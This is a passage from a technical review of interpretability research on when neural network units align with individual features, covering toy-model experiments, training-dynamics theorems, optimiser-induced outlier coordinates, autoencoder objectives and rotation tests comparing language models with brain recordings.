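### Similar losses, different units

The outcome can also depend on the learning rate and the initial biases. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 sparse features from a random projection onto 64 dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 1/64, so an input had eight active features on average. The main networks had 1,024 hidden ReLU units with biases, followed by a linear output.

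To score a unit, they activated one feature at a time and divided the unit's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features. A unit that responds to two features with strengths 1 and 0.25, for example, scores 0.8. They counted a unit as dedicated to a single feature if it scored above 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached indistinguishable losses but had very different numbers of dedicated units. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one dedicated unit and five had two. The other four had units that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many more units were mixed, and most of the mixed units responded to most of the features.

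Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that these solutions lie in separate basins of the loss. If a path of equal loss connected the solutions, they would expect the number of dedicated units to keep drifting after the loss levelled off, but in the main experiment it mostly did not. This evidence is indirect, because a flat path would give gradient descent no consistent direction to follow.

The dedicated units had moderately negative biases, while the most mixed units had positive ones. A negative bias helps keep interference from activating a dedicated unit. Suppose the projected features have length 1 and a unit's weights match one of them. Another feature typically overlaps with it by 1/√64 = 0.125. With seven other features active, the combined interference is typically about 0.19, compared with up to 1 from the unit's own feature. A bias a few tenths below zero therefore keeps the unit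 inactive on most inputs that lack its feature.

Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to steer training. They started the biases near −1, so low that no unit was active and the gradient was zero. Weight decay on the biases alone then slowly moved them towards zero until units became active and ordinary learning could start. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks minimised the original loss.

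Networks trained this way had many dedicated units at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. The starting bias mattered little as long as it was below about −0.125, roughly the negative of the typical size of a unit's input at the start of training. The number of dedicated units dropped sharply with biases closer to zero. An L1 penalty on activity produced similar numbers of dedicated units, but with a slightly higher task loss. The penalty changes which solutions are optimal, whereas the initial bias only affects which solution training reaches.

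Even the best-aligned networks kept some mixed units, which respond to many features. With 64 input dimensions, 65 units had positive biases, and nearly all of these were mixed. Together they computed an approximately linear function that adjusted the outputs of the dedicated units. Networks with 32 and 128 input dimensions had 33 and 130 units with positive biases. These codes are therefore not strictly aligned, although almost every feature has its own unit.

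The losses sometimes differed. Networks that started with negative biases had slightly lower losses than those that started near zero when they had more than 512 units, and slightly higher losses when they had 256 to 512. On a harder task that required the absolute values of the features, the networks with more dedicated units had lower losses. Training on that task needed a high learning rate or slower bias decay in addition to a negative starting bias.

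Dedicated units also became less common once a typical input contained more than about 16 active features, and almost none remained at about 128, which is twice the number of input dimensions.

### Turning first and growing later

The experiments do not explain why training leads to aligned units from one starting point and mixed units from another. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a very simple task, training aligns every unit even though the loss does not require it.

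The inputs x are Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance 1, and the target is βθ·x, where θ is a fixed vector of length 1. The network has m ReLU units, no biases, and a linear output that sums the units' activity. With two units, the fit is perfect only if one unit points along θ and the other along −θ, forming an ON–OFF pair.

With four or more units, pairs of opposite units can point elsewhere, as in the mixed paired code. For instance, if the target is x₁, four units along ±(0.8, 0.6) and ±(0.8, −0.6) can represent it exactly:

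x₁ = 0.625 × [(0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂) + (0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)]

Each of the two sums in the brackets comes from one opposite pair. The error is zero on every input, so the gradient is also zero, and a network that starts at this solution stays there.

The theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent, which updates both layers after each randomly chosen example. The network starts with small weights of suitable sizes and directions. With high probability, every unit ends up close to θ or −θ, depending on the initial sign of its output weight, and the network fits the target closely. Smaller initial weights, a smaller learning rate and more data can make the final angles and the final error as small as desired.

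During the first phase, the units change direction while the network's output is still close to zero, so the error is almost exactly minus the target. The pull on a unit with incoming weights w then depends on the average of (θ·x)x over the inputs where w·x is positive. Each input x and its mirror image −x give the same value of (θ·x)x, and exactly one of them activates the unit. The active half of the data therefore always contributes half of the full average, which is θ/2. As a result, every unit is pulled towards θ or −θ, whatever its current direction.

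Let A be the size of the unit's output weight and B the component of its incoming weights along its target direction θ. A grows at a rate proportional to B, and B at a rate proportional to A, so their sum grows exponentially while their difference decays. The component of the incoming weights perpendicular to θ hardly changes.

Suppose a unit starts at a right angle to θ, with A = 1, B = 0 and a perpendicular part of 1, all measured on the same tiny scale. Once A + B has grown by a factor of 20, A and B are both about 10. The perpendicular part is still 1, so the unit is within about 6 degrees of θ.

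In the second phase, the units grow until the network fits the target. The hardest part of the proof is showing that this growth does not undo the alignment. Units on the same side stabilise one another on average, and units on opposite sides hardly interact because they are rarely active on the same inputs. In one experiment with 1,000 units, all were first within about 3 degrees of their final directions at step 3,540, and the loss did not fall below one millionth until step 6,440.

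The starting weights also determine how much each unit contributes. A unit's final share is nearly proportional to the square of its initial A + B. If two units on the same side start with A = 1, one with B = 1 and the other with B = 0, they end up with shares of 80% and 20%. Both units respond to the same variable, so the unequal shares don't affect whether they are aligned.

The aligned solutions also have the lowest possible total strength, which is the sum over units of the output weight's size times the length of the incoming weights. In the example with four tilted units, this total is 2.5, compared with 2 for an aligned solution. Training finds an aligned optimum here without a penalty on total strength, even though most optima are mixed.

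However, the target contains only one feature, so the theorem does not establish whether training would keep two features apart, and the turning phase alone would not. Suppose the network has to output two uncorrelated features, e₁ and e₂, with equal variances and a distribution symmetric around zero. In each unit, the incoming and output weights for e₁ amplify each other, and those for e₂ do the same at an equal rate, so the starting weights determine which mixture the unit turns towards. If the two pairs of weights initially sum to 0.8 and 0.6, the unit turns towards 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂. For Gaussian features and rotation-invariant starting weights, all mixtures remain equally likely throughout training, because rotating the features and the outputs together leaves the task unchanged.

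### Clusters that compete for units

Units can specialise during the turning phase if the target makes some directions better than their mixtures. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera et al., 2026) studies data that fall into K clusters. Cluster c has a mean μ_c and a predictive direction v_c, and within the cluster, the target depends only on v_c·x. The network does not receive the cluster labels.

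The first theorem assumes 2K input dimensions, with a separate axis for each mean and each predictive direction. The K clusters are equally likely, and each is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The target is y = (t³ − 3t)/√6, where t = v_c·x. The network has one layer of m ReLU units and no biases. Each unit's incoming weight vector starts in a random direction with the same small length, and the output weights start at zero. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the full data distribution.

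For almost every set of starting directions, the theorem assigns each unit to one cluster. If the initial weights are small enough, then at some point early in training every unit's incoming weights lie as close as desired to the plane spanned by its cluster's μ_c and v_c. The assignments are random and independent, and each unit is equally likely to be assigned to any cluster. With probability at least 1 − Ke^(−m/K), every cluster gets at least one unit. For 25 clusters, 196 units are enough for a 99% probability.

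The proof again starts from the period when the network's output is negligible. Each unit then turns in the direction that increases the size of the correlation between its activity and the target. Let a unit of length 1 have weight a on a cluster's mean and weight b on its predictive direction, both taken as positive. That cluster contributes to the correlation in proportion to

a b³ exp(−a²/2)

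A unit devoted to one cluster does best with a ≈ 0.46 and b ≈ 0.89, where this expression is 0.29. If the unit divides its weights equally between two clusters, the total falls to 0.15. Mixed directions can still have zero gradient, but they are unstable, so training from a random start almost never ends at one. The linear target of Tsikouras and colleagues creates no such competition, since a mixture of two equally strong features does as well as either feature alone.

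Both a and b are positive at the best direction, so a specialised unit still combines two input variables, the cluster's mean direction and its predictive direction. If these count as separate features, the unit is mixed. Even if the cluster counts as the feature, the theorem concerns the unit's weights and does not prove that the unit is inactive on inputs from other clusters.

Abedsoltan and colleagues measured both properties in networks with 4,096 hidden units, trained on data with 25 well-separated clusters. They called a unit specialised if its weight vector was within about 26 degrees of one cluster's plane (a cosine of at least 0.9). For each specialised unit, they checked whether more than half of its activity energy came from inputs in that cluster.

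The experiments included two gated activations, ReGLU and SwiGLU, as well as ReLU and GELU. A gated unit computes two weighted sums of its input, applies a nonlinearity to one and multiplies the result by the other. It counted as specialised only if both sets of weights lay near the same cluster's plane. In the table, "active" units are those that account for 99.9% of the network's total unit importance.

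| Activation | Active units | Specialised units (share of active) | Mostly one cluster (share of specialised) | Specialised and mostly one cluster (share of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41% |

Randomly oriented weights produced no specialised units, so chance does not explain these numbers. But even with gated activations, fewer than half of the active units were both specialised and mainly active for one cluster. In the theorem, every unit specialises early in training, but 84% of the active ReLU units in the finished network were not specialised, which shows how limited the theorem is. The experiment used different target functions and its own training procedure, so we cannot tell whether those units never specialised or later lost their specialisation.

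Some units still specialised in a harder experiment with 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, where the directions of different clusters overlapped. Of the active ReLU units, 22% were specialised, and 99.5% of those responded mainly to one cluster. For ReGLU, the figures were 75% and 99.2%.

### A unit that need not settle on one frequency

Modular addition is a standard task for studying learned features. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Trained networks often solve the task with waves, and in some settings individual units tend to settle on a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) presents a counterexample to the claim that a single ReLU unit that is active at the start always settles on one frequency.

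For inputs a and b, the unit's activity is ReLU(u(a) + v(b)). The unit adds this activity times w(c) to the score of each possible answer c. It has a single frequency if u, v and w, minus their averages, are all waves of the same frequency over the numbers 0 to p − 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over all p² input pairs. This loss is low when the network gives the right answers high probabilities.

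Memana's counterexample starts with a unit that is active for only one pair, (0, 0). Its output weight for the correct answer, 0, is negative and its other output weights are zero, so the unit makes the correct answer less likely. Gradient descent corrects this by raising the negative weight and lowering the unit's activity at the same time. If the weight is negative enough, the activity reaches zero first. No input then activates the unit, so its gradient is zero and its weights stop changing.

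For p = 5, let the initial activity be s = 1 and let the correct answer's output weight start g = 1 below the others. Throughout training, g² − 0.625s² keeps its initial value of 0.375. When s reaches zero, the correct answer's output weight is therefore still √0.375 ≈ 0.61 below the others.

In the example, all entries of u other than u(0) have the same negative value, and v has the same form. Subtracting their averages leaves u, v and w as spikes at 0. A spike's energy is spread equally over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. For p = 5, each of the two frequencies has half of the energy, and for p = 101, each of the 50 frequencies has 2%.

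Starting weights near these lead to the same kind of failure, so Gaussian initial weights produce it with positive probability. Memana does not estimate that probability, which is likely to be small for large p because this construction needs a unit that is active for exactly one of the p² pairs.

An appendix, which the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol first drafted, gives stronger counterexamples. In one, the unit stays active forever and memorises a single pair of inputs, but its energy is spread equally over all frequencies. Another uses ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size. The proofs rely on a range of inputs where the activation and its gradient are exactly zero, so the question remains open for softplus, which is positive everywhere. The proofs also do not cover momentum, Adam or random batches.

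A single unit cannot solve modular addition, and in a larger network other units could change the error and therefore the gradient. The counterexamples show that training does not always lead an active unit to a single frequency, but most units in wide networks could still do so.

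## Can the optimiser, noise or an ordering of units create alignment?

The proof that a rotationally symmetric network ends up with mixed units assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that treats all directions in the hidden layer alike. Many networks break one of these assumptions even without a ReLU or an energy penalty. Most networks are trained with the Adam optimiser, some add noise to each unit separately, and some use losses that rank the units. Each of these can give a layer a privileged basis, but the features need not align with it.

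### One step of Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. It moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. On the first step this ratio is +1 or −1, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount.

This rule does not commute with rotations. Take the two-feature linear network again, with W_out at half its correct size, and suppose Adam's first step changes each weight by 0.1:

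| | Aligned start | Rotated start |
|---|---|---|
| First unit before the step | e₁ | 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ |
| First unit after the step | 1.1e₁ | 0.9e₁ − 0.7e₂ |

Under plain gradient descent, the mixed unit kept its proportions. In this step with Adam, its smaller weight grows from 75% to 78% of the larger one. Adam has broken the symmetry, but it has moved the unit slightly further from the axis. Adam alone also did not align the units in the linear networks of Whittington and colleagues.

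Adam might still favour some aligned codes indirectly. If every weight into a unit changes by η, the unit's input changes by at most η times the L1 norm of the previous layer's activation vector. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) uses such bounds to argue that Adam favours activations with a small L1 norm, and reports measurements consistent with this. An L1 penalty helps to align sparse features but not uniform ones, so any such benefit from Adam would depend on the data.

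### Outliers in the residual stream

The best-studied effect of Adam is in the residual stream of transformers. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through linear maps, so its coordinates should be interchangeable. But Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2023). In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates were outliers.

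They measured the effect by computing the kurtosis of each token's 1,280 coordinates and averaging over tokens. If every feature lies along a random direction, the coordinates look Gaussian and the kurtosis is 3. A single coordinate 20 times the typical size of the others raises it to about 74. A random rotation spreads that coordinate's value over all 1,280 coordinates, adding about 0.56 times the typical size to each, and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3 in its own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

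Elhage and colleagues then tested other explanations:

- **Normalisation.** Standard LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each one its own learned scale, so it depends on the basis. A version with one shared scale and no mean subtraction left the outliers in place.
- **Rounding in the forward pass.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating the stream of a trained model, with all its weight matrices adjusted to match, barely changed the loss.
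- **Rounding during training.** They trained new models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates where the layers compute, but not in the stream itself. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original.

The last result also shows that the model does not need the outliers to perform well. Adam was the most likely remaining cause of the outliers, and the researchers provisionally attributed them to it.

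In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested whether the optimiser can create alignment by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 under gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

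Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, added a control called OrthoAdam, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in those coordinates, and rotates the step back. They compared optimisers on a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with one shared normalisation scale and a modified softmax that lets an attention head ignore every token. Lower perplexity means less prediction error.

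| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (also rescales each weight) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam trained as fast as Adam but did not produce the outliers. This suggests that the outliers come from the coordinates in which Adam rescales updates, rather than from adaptive step sizes in general.

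Adam is only part of the explanation. Even with OrthoAdam, kurtosis rose to 381 when each coordinate had its own normalisation scale again, and to 323 with the ordinary softmax. The softmax result is puzzling because rotating the stream leaves the attention scores unchanged, so the symmetry argument does not predict it.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with 1.4-billion-parameter models. They used Muon, an optimiser that replaces a gradient matrix UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ. Rotating the gradient rotates this step, so Muon has no preferred coordinates. Switching to Muon did not remove the outliers by itself. A model trained without Adam still had an excess kurtosis of 361, compared with 1,819 for the standard Adam model. Adding a single normalisation scale and extra learned matrices next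 to the embeddings reduced it to 0.04.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found less outlier growth when Adam had a lower learning rate or a larger ε, the small constant in the denominator of its update. When ε is large compared with the gradients, Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same number, so it behaves more like gradient descent with momentum.

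### Do the outlier coordinates encode features?

High kurtosis shows that some coordinates are special, but not that they encode anything. A coordinate that equals 20 on every input produces high kurtosis but carries no information. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are large whatever the input, and suspect they are artefacts of the optimiser.

Outliers may also have a use unrelated to features. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they let a network control the strength of its other activity. Normalisation divides the vector by its typical size, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the rest. If 1,279 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and the last one is 100, the others shrink to about a third of their original size.

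Some features may end up on the axes. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that sparse autoencoder features align with the outlier coordinates, but give no results. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam, by rescaling the MLP's output weights separately, could connect each stream coordinate to a few MLP units, and that the coordinate would then inherit those units' tuning. They don't test this. The case that Adam creates special axes is therefore much stronger than the case that it puts features on them.

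### Independent noise in a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder's penalty favours a standard Gaussian, which has no preferred directions, but the usual encoder adds noise to each unit independently. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that this simplification breaks the rotational symmetry. Researchers probably adopted independent noise for convenience, which is why the title calls the effect an accident.

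For a linear decoder, the argument takes a few steps:

1. Let Jⱼ be the column of the decoder that multiplies unit j, and σⱼ² the variance of that unit's noise. The noise adds Σⱼ σⱼ²‖Jⱼ‖² to the reconstruction error.
2. The penalty contains −½ log σⱼ² for each unit, so the noise cannot shrink to zero. The best σⱼ² is inversely proportional to ‖Jⱼ‖², which means that units with a strong effect on the output get little noise.
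3. With this choice, the remaining loss depends on the columns only through the logarithm of the product of their lengths.
4. The product of two lengths is at least the area of the parallelogram that the columns span, and equals it only if the columns are orthogonal. Rotating the code changes the lengths but not the area, so the best rotation makes the columns orthogonal.

Suppose the data have standard deviations of 2 and 1 along their two principal components, and the code has two uncorrelated units of variance 1. If each unit encodes one component, the columns have lengths 2 and 1, with a product of 2. After a 45-degree rotation, both lengths are about 1.58 and the product is 2.5. If both standard deviations are 1, however, the columns are orthogonal at every angle, so the noise does not determine the rotation.

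Rolínek and colleagues extend the analysis to nonlinear decoders, where the result holds locally. Near each data point, changing one unit should alter the output in a direction orthogonal to the change any other unit makes. They use this to explain β-VAE's good disentanglement scores. The explanation works only if the true features of those images also change the pixels in roughly orthogonal directions, which depends on the data rather than the method.

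### Principal components and features

If the data are two features with variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the first principal component lies at an angle θ from the axis of e₁, where

tan 2θ = 2c/(v₁ − v₂)

| v₁ | v₂ | c | Angle from the nearest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 degrees |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 11 degrees |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 32 degrees |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 45 degrees |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | undetermined |

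The components match the features only when the features are uncorrelated and have different variances. With equal variances, even a correlation of 0.01 produces units that mix the features equally. If the features have equal variances and no correlation, every pair of perpendicular directions has the same variances, so the covariance doesn't distinguish the features from their mixtures. In a finite sample, chance correlations would then determine the angle of the components.

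Principal components can mix even independent features if the features move the data along overlapping directions. Suppose two independent features, e₁ and e₂, have equal variance and move the data along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The principal components are then proportional to e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. If the features are uniformly distributed, the best nonnegative linear code for the same data under the energy penalties of Whittington and colleagues is aligned, because the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, below their threshold of 0.75. So two methods that both break the rotational symmetry can differ in whether they align units with features, even on the same data.

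### Unequal penalties and slow rotation

When every unit of a linear autoencoder has the same L2 penalty, the units mix the principal directions, but *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* shows that a singular value decomposition of the trained decoder recovers these directions. Individual units align with the principal directions if the penalty strength differs between units. The proof in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* requires the penalty strengths to be smaller than the variances of the components the network should learn.

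With two units, penalties λ₁ < λ₂ and component variances σ₁² > σ₂², rotating the best code by θ adds

2(λ₂ − λ₁)(s₁ − s₂) sin²θ

to the loss, where sₖ = 1 − λₖ/σₖ² is the squared length of unit k's incoming weights in the best code. If λ₁ = λ₂, the extra loss is zero at every angle. For variances of 4 and 1 and penalties of 0.1 and 0.2, the extra loss at 45 degrees is only 0.0175, in data with a total variance of 5. Near θ = 0 it is flatter still, unlike the sharp corner that nonnegativity produces.

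The theorem also shows that every local minimum is global, so gradient descent reaches the principal components as long as it escapes saddle points. The "eventually" in the title refers to how long this takes. Training quickly finds the right subspace, but the learned directions then rotate very slowly within it, while the reconstruction error barely changes.

Training speed depends on the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature at the optimum to the flattest. The paper derives a lower bound on this number, assuming the best possible choice of penalties. The bound is about 580 for ten components with variances 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and about 6,200 for twenty components with variances from 20 down to 1. Adding a term to the update that explicitly rotates the code made training much faster, so the slowness comes from these losses and not from the problem itself.

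### Ordering units by usefulness

Matryoshka learning trains a code so that its first few units work on their own. The usual version applies the loss only at some lengths, such as the first 2, 4 and 8 units, so the units added between one length and the next can still rotate among themselves. Talukder and colleagues study a full-prefix version, which sums the task losses for the first unit alone, the first two, the first three, and so on up to all d units.

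Their theorem applies to linear autoencoders when the d largest principal component variances of the data are all different. At every global optimum, decoder column k points along principal component k, up to sign. The proof uses the fact that no m units can reconstruct the data better than the first m principal components. The ordered code reaches this limit for every m at once, so every optimal code must reach it too.

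The published proof then allows a rotation within each prefix, which contradicts the theorem's statement, but the statement is correct. Unit m's contribution is the reconstruction from m units minus the reconstruction from m − 1 units, and for an optimal code it equals the m-th component. Only the unit's sign and scale remain free, and requiring decoder columns of length 1 fixes the scale.

For component variances of 4 and 1, a code rotated by θ has a total loss of 1 + 3 sin²θ. This favours the unrotated code much more strongly than unequal penalties do. If both variances are 1, the loss is 1 at every angle, so the features are again undetermined.

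Earlier work on nested dropout, which randomly switches off all units after some position, had already found the same axes for reconstruction. Talukder and colleagues add evidence that the axes change with the objective. They built a data set with 50 high-variance inputs that carry no information about the class and 19 low-variance inputs that separate 20 classes. Units trained to reconstruct the data aligned almost perfectly with the principal components, which lie mostly in the uninformative inputs, while units trained to separate the classes aligned with the directions that do this best. On real clothing images, the units still aligned well with the principal components, apart from later ones with similar variances, but alignment with the class-separating directions was worse. They attribute this to the optimisation.

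In a nonlinear classifier of handwritten digits with a 16-unit code, the first three units were enough for nearly full accuracy. A code trained with an L1 penalty that rises from unit to unit needed about six. The average size of a unit's activity also better predicted how well that unit alone could identify the digit in the first code, with a rank correlation of 0.96, against 0.85 in the L1 code.

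A useful unit can still mix features. If a label depends on e₁ + e₂, the best single unit for predicting it encodes the sum. Ordering the units by usefulness recovers the individual features only if the task rewards encoding them separately.

### Restricting each unit to a few values

Hsu and colleagues' latent quantization restricts each unit to a small set of values. Suppose two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1, in all nine combinations. An aligned code needs three values per unit. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the units instead encode the sum and difference of the features, which take five values each, so units limited to three values cannot represent them.

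But a nonlinear encoder could assign the nine combinations to the nine available codes in any order. All of these assignments preserve the information, but most mix the features. They also differ in how complicated the decoder must be. It can read each feature from one unit if the code is aligned, but needs something closer to a lookup table if the code is scrambled. Hsu and colleagues therefore combine quantization with unusually strong weight decay, which discourages complicated decoders. Unlike methods based on principal components, this approach does not require the features to have different variances.

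### Moving the axes of the activation function

An elementwise activation function normally favours the units, but it can be applied along other directions. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained small image autoencoders this way. One network had 24 units and a version of tanh that acts along 48 directions. After training, activation vectors clustered around some of those directions, or midway between them, rather than around the units. Bird used gradient descent with momentum, Gaussian initial weights and no normalisation, so that nothing else would favour the units.

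The later comparison between elementwise and rotation-symmetric activation functions shows how strong the effect can be. Bird trained autoencoders on small photographs and examined an 18-unit layer before any activation function, so any clustering there could not be a direct result of tanh limiting its output. During training, the number of activation vectors within about 41 degrees of a plane spanned by two units' axes rose from roughly 2,000 to 200,000 with ordinary tanh, but stayed near 2,000 with the rotation-symmetric version. Replacing tanh with a leaky ReLU and its rotation-symmetric counterpart produced a similar difference.

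Many of the clusters in the elementwise networks lay on the diagonals between axes, where two units are equally active. Someone examining single units would see both respond to the same inputs, even though the activation function determined where the clusters formed. In preliminary results, stronger clustering was also associated with higher reconstruction error, which suggests that the activation function imposed structure that the images did not have.

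## Do trained networks and brains behave as the theory predicts?

Nobody has a complete list of features for a language model or a brain, so researchers cannot check directly whether each unit depends on only one feature. They can test the weaker claim that the units are better coordinates than randomly chosen directions.

### The rotation test

The test compares a source system with a target system on the same stimuli, such as a set of sentences. It builds on earlier work that matched units between networks, including Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*. The version that de Varda and colleagues applied to language models has four steps:

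1. For each target unit, find the source unit whose activity correlates with it most strongly, positively or negatively, on some of the stimuli.
2. Measure the correlation of each pair on new stimuli, and average over the target units.
3. Rotate the source's activation vectors at random and repeat the first two steps.
4. Search for the rotation that gives the best match.

A rotation preserves all distances between activation vectors, so any drop in step 3 must come from the change of axes.

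The axes can be compared with those of another network or a brain, or with a list of features. Comparing them with another system tests whether they recur, while comparing them with features tests whether they are interpretable. These tests can give different results. Suppose, for example, that two independent features have equal variance and the mixed code rotates them by 37 degrees.

| Source | Target | Original units | Random rotation (average) | Best rotation |
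|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned code | The features | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Mixed code | A second network with the same mixed code | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Mixed code | The features | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |

The mixed units recur perfectly in the second network, but they match the features less well than random directions do.

The random score is high here because there are only two units. It can also be high in a wide layer if most of the variance lies along a few directions, because many axes then carry similar signals. The best rotation helps show how much a given drop matters.

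### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues tested 12 language models from six families, with up to 3 billion parameters. They averaged each sentence's residual-stream activity over its tokens. When they matched Pythia-160M with the other models on 627 sentences, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 comparisons. In one comparison, with a second copy of Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed, the correlation was higher, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by a similar amount.

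The brain data came from two experiments in which people read the same sentences in an fMRI scanner. Each target unit was a voxel, a small block of brain tissue, in the language network. Among the most reliable voxels, rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and all 12 models showed a drop in both. When de Varda and colleagues included every voxel in the language network, the original axes scored 0.044 and 0.047, random rotations scored 0.037 and 0.036, and the best rotations scored 0.057 and 0.067. The original axes were only about a third of the way from random to best.

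A voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons, so these results concern small regions of the brain rather than single cells.

The third set of targets consisted of linguistic features:

| Feature | Advantage of original axes over random ones | Models with an advantage | Correlation after best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
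| Correct category for a noun | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

For every target, the original axes fell well short of the best rotation in all 12 models, which is why de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". A single rotation fitted to all the feature tasks together did about as well as separate ones, so the shortfall does not arise because each feature needs a different rotation. These features could therefore lie much closer to the axes than they do. However, the matching rule lets several features share one axis, and moving these features closer to the axes might push other features away.

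The researchers also predicted each feature from all the units at once. In every model, these predictions relied on fewer units in the original coordinates than after a random rotation. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' finding that a few MLP units can support a grammar task, although the result here is for the residual stream.

Most of the original axes' advantage over random axes developed during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds, at five sizes and 29 points in training. The average advantage began at 0.003, which was not clearly different from zero, and ended at 0.014. It grew most after about step 30,000 of 143,000. In the four larger sizes, the match between paired models peaked early in training, fell and then partly recovered, even as the advantage grew.

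These results show that a privileged basis, the first requirement for alignment, develops in the residual stream. They only partly support the second requirement, that features lie on the axes. They do not test the theorems about nonnegative codes, because the stream's coordinates can be negative. Adam is a possible cause of the privileged basis, but the study did not compare optimisers. Attention is not necessary, because the three Mamba models, which have no attention layers, showed the same pattern as the transformers.

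### Networks for vision and hearing

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report similar results for networks and brain systems that process natural sensory stimuli. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks for the same sense. De Varda and colleagues report that, in the 2026 journal version of that study, the original axes were much closer to the best rotation than they are in language models. They suggest that language may require each hidden state to support many kinds of structure at once, from word endings to reasoning, which would favour mixed units. No experiment has yet tested this explanation.

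Earlier studies of image classifiers seem to disagree about whether the same axes recur across networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared convolutional networks with different starting weights, architectures and training data, and found that their axes matched better than chance. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) found that networks trained from different starting weights did not converge on the same units. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match, and at most widths two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

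Both findings can be correct, because networks can share more structure along their units than along random directions and still be far from having the same units. In the Pythia results, the match between two models can fall while the advantage of their original axes grows, so the conclusion depends on the standard.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether later layers could undo a rotation. They rotated the inputs to a layer's nonlinearity in a trained image classifier, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, and when they did this to successive layers, the loss was similar to that from leaving those layers untrained. Like the experiment by Godfrey and colleagues, this supports the proof that a general rotation cannot pass through an elementwise nonlinearity. But it does not test whether features lie on the axes, or whether a network trained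 with the rotation from the start would do equally well.

A third approach changes the axes during training. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers either to match one layer of a reference network or to avoid matching it. At every layer, the networks trained to match were more accurate than those trained to avoid matching, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. The researchers take this as evidence that particular axes help when the activation function is nonlinear. However, their measure of similarity also depends on the information in the whole layer, so networks trained to avoid a match may have lost useful information as well as useful axes. A comparison with rotation-symmetric activation functions would test the role of the nonlinearity more directly.

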